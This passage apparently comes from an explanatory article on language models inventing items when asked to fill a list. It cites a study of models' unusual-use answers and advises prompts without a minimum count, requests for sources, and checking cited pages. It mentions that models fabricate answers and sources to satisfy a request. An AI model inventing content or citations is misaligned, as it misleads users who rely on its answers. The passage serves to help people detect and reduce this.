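The risk may be smaller for ordinary requests. When Yang and colleagues asked models for unusual uses for objects, nearly all the answers fell within the human range. However, the test collected single answers, so the models didn't have to fill a list. Unusual uses for a rope are also easier to defend than unusual cancer treatments.

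Setting no minimum number of answers can make a model less likely to invent some, as in the prompt "List the angles that experienced woodworkers commonly recommend, even if there is only one." Users can also ask for a source for each angle, although a model can invent sources too. If the model uses retrieval, a reader or another program can open the cited page and check that someone recommends an angle such as 35 degrees.
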